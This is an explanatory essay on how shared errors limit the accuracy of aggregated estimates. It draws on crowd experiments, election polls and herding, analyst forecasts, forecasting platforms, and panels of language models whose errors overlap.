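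Becker and colleagues also tested centralized networks, in which one person was connected to everyone else. The group's estimate moved towards that person's answer, becoming more accurate when this brought it closer to the truth and less accurate when it didn't.

Lorenz and colleagues and Becker and colleagues are therefore consistent on how influence affects the spread of answers. They differ on whether accurate people resist changing their answers enough to move the average, and this could easily vary with the questions. People who have counted calories may know that they are good at it, but it is less obvious that voters with good information about an election know that it is good.

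*Crowd control* reports a different kind of unequal revision. People followed estimates higher than their own more readily than lower ones, so low answers rose more than high answers fell, and the average went up. Jayles and colleagues strengthened this effect by choosing which estimates to show. People tend to underestimate large quantities, and in earlier data the logarithm of the median estimate was typically about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth. If a group's median was 10,000, the researchers therefore showed its members the estimates closest to about 28,000. This improved the group's accuracy more than showing estimates chosen at random or those closest to the median.

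The method requires data on how people err on similar questions, but nobody needs to know the true value. A pollster with such data could correct the median directly, without showing people selected estimates. Showing them makes more sense when the aim is to improve people's own beliefs.

### Averaging small groups after discussion

People in these experiments exchanged only numbers. In a discussion they can also exchange reasons, which might correct an error they all share. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested this on a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, 2018). Each person first worked alone to answer general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People then discussed some of the questions in groups of five, tried to agree on an answer, and answered alone again.

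Averaging the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than averaging the initial answers. The average from as few as four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individuals' initial answers.

Twenty people could hardly beat thousands whose errors were independent, so the thousands must have shared an error, and discussion must have removed some of it. For example, one member of a group might point out how many storeys a building of a certain height would have, giving the other four a better way to estimate.

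The groups also didn't hear each other, so one group's mistake couldn't reach the others. In a single discussion among all 5,180 people, one persuasive mistake could have spread to everyone.

A pollster could copy this design by asking several small groups of voters to discuss the race and averaging their conclusions, but it is unclear how much this would help. People discussing the height of the Eiffel Tower can catch a bad estimate by checking it against related facts they know. Voters who have all read the same misleading article may have nothing to check it against, and their discussion would then mostly repeat it.

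### Hiding earlier forecasts

Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied real forecasts on Estimize, a website that averages users' predictions of companies' earnings into a consensus. Da and Huang tracked how much public information each user viewed before making a forecast. Users who viewed more gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate, because less private information went into it.

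Users choose how much to look at, so these comparisons could reflect differences between the users or the companies. Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize to hide other people's forecasts from randomly selected users and for randomly selected stocks. The consensus of these "blind" forecasts was more accurate. Because of the experiment, Estimize began hiding earlier forecasts from its users as a rule in November 2015.

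The two kinds of accuracy can move in opposite directions even if no forecaster makes a mistake. Suppose ten people forecast a company's earnings, and each has a private signal with an independent error of variance 1. If they can't see each other's forecasts, each forecast has variance 1 and the average has variance 0.1. Now suppose they forecast in turn, and each person sees all the earlier forecasts and combines them perfectly with their own signal. The second forecast averages two signals, the third averages three, and so on.

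| | Average variance of one forecast | Variance of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees earlier forecasts | 1 | 0.10 |
| Everyone sees earlier forecasts | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The individual forecasts are far better in the second case, but the consensus is only as good as an average of about six independent forecasts. The first signal is part of all ten forecasts and the last is part of only one, so a plain average gives the first about 29 times as much weight as the last. The double counting happens when the website averages the forecasts, since no individual forecaster counted any signal twice.

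In this ideal case, the last forecast alone would have a variance of 0.1. But real users don't combine forecasts perfectly, so relying on it would be risky. Collecting blind forecasts first and publishing them afterwards is safer and still lets users learn from each other.

### Errors that everyone sees

Errors can also enter messages as they pass between people. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) compared errors that each reader sees separately with errors that all readers see. They put 600 online participants into groups of four and asked them to estimate a room's temperature 25 times. The temperature was between 50 and 250 on a scale without units. An on-screen thermometer always showed the correct temperature, but participants knew only that it might be inaccurate. From the second round on, they also saw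 the other members' previous answers.

In a third of the groups, participants saw these answers exactly. In another third, the computer changed each answer by up to 5 units separately for each reader. In the rest, it changed each answer once, before storing it, so that all three readers saw the same altered number. Salahshour and colleagues counted the rounds in which a group agreed on a wrong value, meaning that its answers were on average within 5 units of their mean, but that mean was at least 5 units from the truth.

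| Other members' answers | Groups | Rounds spent agreeing on a wrong value | Weight given to others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown exactly | 49 | 16% | 0.27 |
| Changed separately for each reader | 51 | 10% | 0.51 |
| Changed once for all readers | 50 | 22% | 0.50 |

In each round, people closed a fraction of the gap between their own answer and the others' answers. This fraction, the weight, was practically the same for both kinds of error, so people were not more trusting when the errors were shared. The difference comes from how well the errors cancel. A group of four sends twelve messages in each round, so there are twelve errors to average out if each message has its own error, but only four if the errors are in the stored answers. The variance of the group's average error is therefore three times as large when the errors are in the stored answers.

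The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of error is fairly good (p = 0.016). However, groups with shared errors did not differ reliably from groups that saw the exact answers (p = 0.278), so the experiment doesn't show that adding shared errors is worse than adding none. Much of the difference between the two kinds of error may come from separate errors helping. Groups with separate errors were more likely than groups that saw exact answers to abandon a wrong value they had agreed on, perhaps because the errors kept people from settling on an answer too early.

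Participants were also biased before seeing anyone else's answer. They answered 14 to 18 units too low on average, probably because the higher readings seemed implausible for a room. When four people share a bias, each sees three answers that seem to confirm it. Salahshour and colleagues found that the average bias of a group's first answers predicted a member's later errors better than that member's own first bias did.

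The finding about shared bias is weaker than the one about messages, because the experimenters randomly assigned the type of error but not the starting bias. Everyone in a group saw the same thermometer, and people underestimated more when the reading was high. A group in a hot room would therefore tend to start with a large shared bias and make large errors later, even if its members had no influence on each other. If experimenters formed some groups from people with the same bias and others from people with opposite biases, all at the same temperature, they would separate the effect of shared bias from that of temperature.

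Participants' use of the thermometer is harder to explain away. The on-screen reading was right in every round, but after the first round participants' revisions followed the other members' answers much more closely than the reading.

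## Election polls and the errors they share

Unlike most of the groups considered so far, election pollsters find out how accurate their pooled estimate was once the votes are counted. The record covers thousands of polls, enough to estimate how much of their error is shared.

Polls can agree too closely even if pollsters never see each other's results, because pollsters who use similar methods make similar mistakes. Pollsters may also herd, meaning they move their results towards those that others have published. Voters influence each other too, but pollsters can use this by asking voters what they know about each other's intentions.

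### Actual errors and stated errors

A poll of 800 people usually has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. This covers only the error that comes from choosing respondents at random. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level US elections between 1998 and 2014. The table gives errors in the Republican's share of the two-party vote. Errors in the lead are twice as large, because each point one candidate gains is a point the other loses.

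| Office | Polls | Root mean squared error | Expected from random sampling | 95% intervals containing the result | Average size of shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

The last column comes from a model that splits each poll's error into a part shared by all polls of that election and a part specific to that poll. As a check, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted the model to simulated polls with no shared error, and the estimated shared error was only about 0.2 points.

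Shared errors in Senate polls average 2.1 points in size. If they are roughly normally distributed, they account for about half the variance of a Senate poll's error. By the effective-number formula, Senate polls are then worth at most about two independent polls, however many there are. The limit is about 1.8 for polls of governors' races and 2.8 for presidential polls.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several causes of the error that polls share. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people, and they use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, so a surprise in turnout affects all their polls. Supporters of a candidate who is doing badly may also be less willing to answer. The shared errors for different offices in the same state and year had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. Shared error showed no consistent trend over time, although response rates fell from 36% in 1998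 to 9% in 2012.

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) found that polls in the last two weeks before the 2024 election missed the lead by an average of 3.3 points across all offices, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016 (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*). State polls of the presidential race were the most accurate since 1944.

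The task force also calculated the average signed error, in which misses in opposite directions cancel. In the table, a positive signed error means the polls overstated the Democrat's lead.

| Presidential election | National polls, absolute | National polls, signed | State polls, absolute | State polls, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
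| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In 2008, national polls erred much as independent sources would. They missed by 2.2 points on average, but in both directions, so their average was almost exactly right. In 2024, they missed by only slightly more, but nearly all in the same direction, so averaging them removed almost none of the error.

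Turnout explains part of the 2024 miss. It rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in counties that had backed Biden, but most pollsters assumed an electorate distributed much like the previous one. The task force found that most of a pollster's methods had little relationship to the size of its errors.

### Why that year's polls can't reveal a shared bias

Averaging many polls leaves the true lead plus the error they all share. If the polls average a 4-point lead for the mayor, she may be 4 points ahead with no shared error, or she may be 1 point ahead while a shared error adds 3 points to her lead. The polls would look the same in both cases, with the same spread, however many pollsters took part.

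*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) points out that the model behind *The Economist*'s US forecasts allows for shared polling errors but assumes that their expected value is zero. A single year's polls can't show whether it is. The model's other information comes from "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the president's approval rating.

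A forecaster therefore has to assume how large the shared error might be. Suppose the fundamentals suggest a tied race with a standard deviation of 6 points, and many polls average a 4-point lead for the mayor. If all the errors are normally distributed, the forecast depends on the assumed standard deviation of the shared error.

| Assumed standard deviation of shared error | Estimated lead | Chance that the mayor is ahead |
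|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.9 | over 99.9% |
| 3 points | 3.2 | 88% |
| 5 points | 2.4 | 73% |

Past elections can suggest a reasonable standard deviation for the shared error, but they are a poor guide to its direction in the next election. A shared bias does less harm when judging whether a candidate is gaining or losing support because, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, a constant bias cancels out when one poll is subtracted from another.

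### The 2016 forecasts

On the eve of the 2016 US presidential election, *The New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. The website FiveThirtyEight gave her about 71%, the *Huffington Post* 98%, and the Princeton Election Consortium more than 99%. These forecasters had largely the same polls, and much of the difference between their forecasts came from how large an error they thought the polls might share, both within a state and across states.

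Correlation between polling errors across states matters because a candidate can win the presidency through several combinations of states. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in each of three states and needs to win only one of them. If the error in each lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, she has a 77% chance of winning each state.

| Correlation between the states' errors | Chance of winning at least one |
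|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 88% |
| 1 | 77% |

The other two states give Clinton valuable protection against losing one if polling errors are independent across states, but no protection if the errors are perfectly correlated, because any error that loses her one state then loses her all three. According to Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, Trump beat the forecasts of the popular vote by about 2 points and carried nearly all the key swing states.

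Undecided voters may have added to the shared error. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the increase in bias in 2016 to their unusually large number. If undecided voters mostly choose the same candidate, every pollster who leaves them out of the calculation makes the same mistake.

Han and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter by running the *Economist* model on the 2016 polls available two weeks before the election. When they changed the expected shared error from zero to about one point of vote share, or two points of lead, a substantial number of predicted electoral votes moved from one candidate to the other. They conclude that a headline forecast such as an 80% chance of victory can depend heavily on assuming that the expected shared error is zero.

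They also varied how much the model linked states with similar populations, as opposed to linking all states equally. Linking all states equally made the forecast of electoral votes much more concentrated, which seems to contradict the three-state example. This is probably because the model's correlations also determine how much polls in one state inform its estimates for the others. Strong links can make polling errors more damaging while also reducing the model's uncertainty about opinion in every state, so a forecaster can't assume that more correlation always makes the forecast less certain.

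### The 2026 midterms

Polls understated support for Democrats in November 2026, although many people had expected them to overstate it, as they had in three earlier presidential elections. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compared averages of polls from the final three weeks with the results of races where at least 95% of the votes were in. Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average, against a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. This was the fourth-largest miss in the data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

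| 2026 contests | Average understatement of Democrats' lead |
|---|---|
| Senate | 3.3 points |
| House districts | 3.3 points |
| Governor | 3.2 points |
| National House vote | about 5 points |

In the national House vote, the polls showed a lead of about 9 points, while the projected result was a lead of about 14. The largest Senate polling errors were almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina.

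Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to favour either party, at least 18 would have favoured the same party only about 0.4% of the time. The polls still got the broad outcome right. According to Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, they indicated a likely Democratic takeover of the House and enough winnable Senate races for a Democratic majority.

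Morris calls 2026 the first time since 2012 that polls underestimated Democrats overall, though the AAPOR task force found that they also did so in 2022, by 0.6 points. Forecasters had a warning in 2025, when Democrats also beat their polls in Virginia and New Jersey (Draeger, 2025, *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*). A forecaster who instead corrected for the 2.7-point error of 2024 would have increased the average miss in 2026 from 3.5 points to about 6.

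Morris blames most of the miss on likely-voter models, which pollsters use to decide whose answers to count, and thinks the models that relied most on people's past turnout did worst. His evidence comes from his own polls, which he weighted, counting some people's answers more heavily, so that all adults' recalled votes matched Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Among people who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had won the 2024 vote by 5.2 points, almost the same as her 5-point margin among those who did vote in 2026. In September and October, the people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result.

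This suggests that Morris had reached the right people and that asking them whether they would vote worked well. For the 2024 election, however, the AAPOR task force found that pollsters who used turnout records or detailed models were more accurate than those who relied on people's stated plans to vote. A pollster who followed that finding might therefore have chosen the wrong method for 2026.

The figures also show how a common assumption could produce an error of this size. If a pollster forced the likely voters in a sample to match the 2024 result, the sample's past vote would be 6.5 points too favourable to Trump. With the party loyalty that Morris reports, this alone would understate the Democrats' lead by nearly 6 points.

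People's memories can cause a related error. Before the election, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting argued in *Total Recall Bias* that many disappointed Trump voters no longer said they had voted for him. Suppose 1,000 people split evenly in 2024, but 20 of the 500 Trump voters now say they backed Harris. The pollster counts 480 Trump voters and 520 Harris voters, and weights the sample to an even split. The weighted sample contains about 519 real Trump voters instead of 500. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated that this would make polls understate Democrats by one or two points.

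Morris's results don't show how much each cause contributed. He acknowledges that his test would miss Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats and were less likely to answer polls. His explanation also relies heavily on one set of polls, which may have differed from other pollsters' in ways besides how they handled turnout.

*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares five organisations' final polls in six close Senate races. Average errors ranged from 2.1 points for *The New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every poll that missed by more than 5 points understated the Democrat. Each organisation polled only four to six of these races, which were all held on the same day and subject to the same national turnout, so the ranking is weak evidence of who will do best next time.

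### Herding and the spread of published polls

Pollsters have a reason to avoid publishing results that differ from other polls. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that clients and the public punish a pollster who is wrong alone much more than one who is wrong along with everyone else. A pollster with an unusual result may therefore choose a different turnout model or not publish the poll.

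When pollsters herd, or adjust their results toward earlier polls, an average of their polls counts the early ones repeatedly. Suppose ten pollsters publish in turn, and each after the first reports a figure halfway between their own result and the average of the polls already published. The first pollster's result then has a weight of 35% in the final average, and the last has 5%. If the raw results have independent, equally large errors, the final average is only about as accurate as a simple average of 5.7 raw results. The published figures also vary less than the raw ones, so their average looks more reliable than an average of the raw ones would, although it is less accurate.

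The usual test for herding compares the spread of polls with the spread expected from random sampling. In a close two-candidate race, sampling gives each poll's lead a standard deviation of about 100/√n points, where n is the number of respondents, or 3.5 points for 800 people. If a third of voters choose other parties, this falls to about 2.9 points. Real differences between pollsters' methods should widen the spread, so a much narrower one needs an explanation.

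The final polls before Britain's 2015 general election pointed to a near tie between the Conservatives and Labour, but the Conservatives won by more than six points. The British Polling Council's inquiry blamed the miss mainly on unrepresentative samples. It also found that the polls varied less than their sample sizes implied, and it could not rule out herding. Darapaneni and colleagues are less cautious, writing that the inquiry found evidence of herding.

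Before Australia's 2019 election, the last five national polls all gave Labor between 51% and 52% of the vote after preferences, but Labor lost with 48.5%. Five independent polls of 1,500 people each would typically span about three points instead of one. The Australian polling industry's inquiry blamed unrepresentative samples for the error and left open the possibility of herding, in which pollsters adjust their results toward those of other polls.

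In the United States, the AAPOR task force measured the spread of presidential polls within each swing state in the last two weeks of each campaign. The average standard deviation fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 3.3 in 2020 and 2.3 in 2024. By the simple formula, chance alone would produce a spread of 2.3 points only if each poll had about 1,900 respondents.

Weighting by past vote can narrow the spread of polls even if pollsters don't copy each other. Suppose half the electorate voted for each party last time, and 95% of each party's voters will vote the same way again. The lead in an unweighted sample of 800 varies mostly because the sample happens to include too many of one party's past voters. Weighting the sample to an even split removes that variation, leaving only chance differences in how many people switch. This reduces the standard deviation of the lead from 3.5 points to 1.5, so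 a spread of 2.3 points is no reason to suspect copying.

Pasek and colleagues tested for herding by weighting pollsters' raw data themselves. Among samples that recorded people's 2020 votes, the standard deviation of the errors was 7.5 points before weighting and 5.2 after weighting by demographics. Adding 2020 vote to the weighting reduced it to 4.1, on a slightly smaller set of samples, compared with 4.8 under the pollsters' own weights. Applying the same weighting to every sample, with 2020 vote included, therefore produced at least as much agreement as the pollsters had published, with no opportunity for herding.

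The task force also compared each poll with the average of other polls from the week before its release and from the week after. A pollster who copied would be closer to the earlier average. Only one firm was significantly closer to it, and the task force concluded that herding did not explain the agreement. This test is weaker evidence than the weighting experiment because it has limited power in a race as steady as 2024's. If the average is a one-point lead in both weeks, a pollster who changes a four-point lead to one point will match both averages.

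Even when polls agree for an innocent reason, such as weighting to the same past vote, their agreement can mislead an aggregator. The shared weighting replaces separate sampling errors with a common assumption about the electorate. Every poll improves if that assumption is right, but if it is wrong, the polls agree closely on the wrong answer, and the aggregator can't detect the error from their narrow spread.

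Exit polls in India's 2024 general election illustrate the difference between shared error and herding. Darapaneni and colleagues collected eleven polls, whose central estimates gave the governing alliance an average of 366 seats, but it won 293. The polls therefore had a shared error of 73 seats, while the standard deviation of their estimates was only 22. Only one of the eleven published ranges included the result.

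Darapaneni and colleagues call the ratio of these two numbers, about 3.4, the "herding ratio", but accept that it doesn't prove herding. Unrepresentative samples or shared assumptions about turnout would produce the same pattern, and so could a shared mistake in converting votes into seats. The result of the dispersion test is evidence against herding. The pollsters' published ranges implied a standard deviation of about 8 seats from sampling, so their estimates varied almost three times as much as sampling alone would explain. Herding is still possible, since the ranges may have been far too narrow and different methods may have spread the raw estimates even further apart.

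Darapaneni and colleagues want pollsters to disclose their samples, their weights and the difference between their raw and published figures. These disclosures would show directly whether a pollster had moved towards the consensus and help an aggregator identify polls that rely on the same assumption.

### Asking voters about other voters

Expectation polls, which ask people who they think will win, have a good record. In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild and Wolfers compared them with ordinary intention polls, using state-by-state surveys from US presidential elections between 1952 and 2008 that asked the same people both questions. The two questions pointed to different winners in 77 contests, and the expectation question was right in 60 of them, or 78%.

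Chance would hardly ever produce such a result if the 77 contests were independent. They aren't fully independent, because states voting in the same year share a national swing. Still, better samples can't explain why the expectation polls did better, because the same people answered both questions.

In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Galesic and colleagues asked people what share of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. The answers predicted the results of the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than people's own voting intentions did.

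The social-circle question can reduce an error that all ordinary polls share, because respondents describe people who would never answer a poll. Suppose a race is tied, but the challenger's supporters are less willing to respond, so 60% of the sample supports the mayor. The social-circle estimate of the mayor's support is 56% if 80% of each respondent's friends share that respondent's preference, and 52% if only 60% do.

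Asking respondents how their friends will vote works only if they know the answer and if friendships cross party lines. Popular people appear in more social circles, which can bias the result unless the pollster weights for it. The question also does not solve the turnout problem of 2026 unless respondents can judge which of their friends will vote.

Expectation polls have a further weakness, because people learn who is likely to win from the news as well as from friends. When respondents repeat what they have read in published polls, combining their answers with those polls counts the polls twice. The record of expectation polls up to 2008 mostly predates websites that updated polling averages every day, so it may overstate how much independent information the answers contain now. In 2016 most Americans expected Clinton to win, as did the forecasters.

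When voters are asked who will win an election, the majority can be wrong even if fewer than half of them repeat a mistaken poll. Suppose the published polls wrongly put the mayor ahead of her challenger. Some voters repeat the polls, and the rest rely on their friends. Of the voters who rely on friends, 80% correctly say that the challenger will win. If 30% of all voters repeat the polls, 44% of answers favour the mayor, and the majority is right. If 50% repeat them, 60% of answers favour her, and the majority is wrong. The majority becomes wrong once more than 37.5% of voters repeat the polls.

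Asking people how their friends will vote, instead of who will win, should reduce this problem, although people who are unsure about their friends may still guess from the polls. A pollster could measure the effect by asking both questions in races with no published polls. Such races are common. The AAPOR task force found public polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign for only 20 of the 435 House races.

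## Financial analysts, forecasting platforms and panels of language models

Financial analysts revise their forecasts several times before a company reports its earnings, so an aggregator can see changes in the mean forecast as well as its current value. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) prove in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* that the mean gives too much weight to the analysts' shared information and too little to their private information. They correct for this by adding a positive multiple of the mean's latest change, which makes the forecast more precise.

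Suppose the mean forecast of a company's earnings was $2.00 a share last month, and every analyst has seen it. Each analyst has since gathered private evidence, which averages $2.40, and the company will earn that amount. If each analyst gives their own evidence the same weight as last month's mean, the new mean is $2.20. The old mean is part of every forecast, so it keeps half the weight however many analysts there are.

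Write m₀ for the old mean, m₁ for the new one, w for the weight on private evidence and θ for the truth. In a large group,

m₁ = (1 − w)m₀ + wθ, so θ = m₁ + [(1 − w)/w](m₁ − m₀)

Here w is one half, so the multiple is one, and adding the 20-cent change to $2.20 gives $2.40. With only ten analysts, the errors in their private evidence don't average out completely, so the best multiple is about 0.8. The correction is a form of extremizing that starts from the old mean. It resembles pivoting, but the aggregator doesn't have to ask anyone a second question.

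This correction can be wrong when analysts revise their forecasts in response to public news. If a company announcement moved every forecast from $2.00 to $2.20, the new mean would already fully reflect the announcement, and adding the change again would overshoot. The aggregator therefore needs past forecasts to learn which multiple of the change works best on average.

Kim and colleagues' result is mathematical, but *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation* (Crowe, 2010) found the same problem in economic growth forecasts for many countries. A simple adjustment reduced the errors by 5%. Crowe concludes that the individual forecasters weren't irrational, and that they seemed unaware of the problem with their average.

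In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus underreacts. Both can happen at once, as the earnings example shows. If the analysts weighted their private evidence at 60% instead of 50%, their individual forecasts would be less accurate, but the mean would rise from $2.20 to $2.24, closer to the truth. Hiding earlier forecasts on Estimize similarly improved its consensus by keeping more private evidence in it.

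Reweighting can't remove errors that all the analysts share. *Experts' earning forecasts* reports that analysts' average error is 3 to 10 times as large as the spread of their forecasts. If the spread reflects their private errors, even the lower ratio implies a correlation of about 0.9 between analysts' errors, so any number of analysts would provide at most as much information as about 1.1 independent ones. Some of the shared error must come from events that nobody could have foreseen, such as a factory fire.

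### How platforms combine forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' probabilities into a "community prediction". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) describes this as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Using a median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts, and the weighting favors forecasters who have seen the latest news.

If no news arrives, the value of giving recent forecasts more weight depends on whether people can see each other's answers. In the earlier example, ten people forecast in turn, each with one equally accurate private signal. The website could average their forecasts with weights of 1 for the first person, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10.

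| | Variance with equal weights | Variance with more weight on later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees earlier forecasts | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Everyone sees and correctly uses earlier forecasts | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Later forecasts should get more weight in the second row because they contain more signals. In the first row, every forecast contains one signal, so unequal weights waste information. But over the several months a question is open, new evidence could easily matter more than the wasted information.

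Prediction markets such as Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold Markets combine opinions by letting people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as a probability. Traders see the price before they trade, so an aggregator who averages a trader's opinion with the price may count the price twice.

### Errors that language models share

Companies train their language models on overlapping text, so a panel of models may carry much less information than the same number of independent forecasters. Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the value the formula approaches as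 more such models are added.

The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two programs that gave unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75, because the outcome would contribute a variance of 1/4 to both errors and each random number would add only 1/12. The figure of 1.2 correctly measures how little averaging reduces the squared error, but the reduction could be small mostly because the events were unpredictable.

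The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. On 27% of the questions, all three were right and gave probabilities above 95% or below 5%. Removing these questions barely changed the mean correlation, to 0.78. This filter misses answers that only one or two of the models had seen, but those would probably make the models' errors less alike.

Spiro also tested whether language models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the end of October 2022 and February 2023, the community prediction moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth could explain this. The estimated effect of the models was 2.3% of the distance to their answers (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

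This is weak evidence that there was no influence, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate. Spiro also used answers from later models, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The test can't show how much forecasters rely on models now.

People probably influence the models too, since models learn from text that people write. Spiro compared average biases in five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models and Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT, though five areas are too few to be conclusive. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jeddi and others showing that more accurate models agree more with human crowds. The models could be learning the crowd's opinions or getting closer to the same truth, and only the first would make the crowd's evidence count twice.

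With multiple-choice tests, researchers can measure shared errors separately from agreement on right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both models got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
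| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues allowed for these similarities. An aggregator who picks the most accurate models may therefore pick those whose errors overlap most.

Unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If two such models each chose the same tempting answer 70% of the time when wrong, and split the rest equally between two others, they would agree 54% of the time when both were wrong. This agreement is still a problem for the aggregator, since a tempting wrong answer attracts votes even from unrelated models.

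Knowing which company made each model isn't always enough to predict how much their errors overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

### Why repeated runs add so little

An aggregator can also ask one model the same question many times, since the model's answers vary from run to run. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using Fermi questions, whose answers are quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Fifteen fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions.

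Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is its additional average error on this question, and u is the part that changes from run to run. If c has variance A across questions and u has variance B, averaging N runs gives an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

More runs reduce only the last term. Suppose the true answer is 100 and a model answers 400, 1,000 and 2,500 in three runs. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is 1,000. Further runs would estimate the model's typical answer more precisely, but that answer would still be ten times too high.

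The errors that changed between runs of one model were practically uncorrelated, as averaging requires. But the runs also shared an error on each question, which made up 91% of the variance in the typical model, so averaging thirty runs reduced that model's error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the errors on each question had also centred on zero.

Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. By the effective-number formula, five runs of one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, while one run from each of five equally accurate models is equivalent to 1.5.

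All fifteen models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a typical model repeated on each question, so correcting for it would leave most of that error. Fortuna and Bertalanič say the remaining correlation could come from similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key, though they found that mistakes in the key were not the main source.

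### What combining different models gained

A panel of varied models can outperform its members if the aggregator learns how to weight them. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked fifteen models, from small ones that run on a personal computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities on Manifold Markets questions without web access. To rule out leaked answers, Douven compared the aggregation methods on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended.

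| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Take the median | 0.343 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.313 |
| Neural network with learned weights | 0.264 |
| Always answer 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression with learned weights | 0.241 |

The median and the plain average both did worse than always answering 50%. The logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions, did slightly better than always answering 50% and better than any single model.

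The learned weights were larger for models whose errors were less correlated with those of the rest, and were almost unrelated to the models' individual accuracy. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights. A negative weight can remove an error that several models share, as it can with two unequal sources whose errors overlap.

Some of the gain may have come from giving less extreme answers. Douven found a simple formula, based only on the difference between the answers of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, that scored 0.243 on the same 94 questions. It can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. Douven also used about half of those questions to find the formula, so its score looks better than it would on new ones. Douven didn't compare the learned methods with an ordinary average moved towards 50%.

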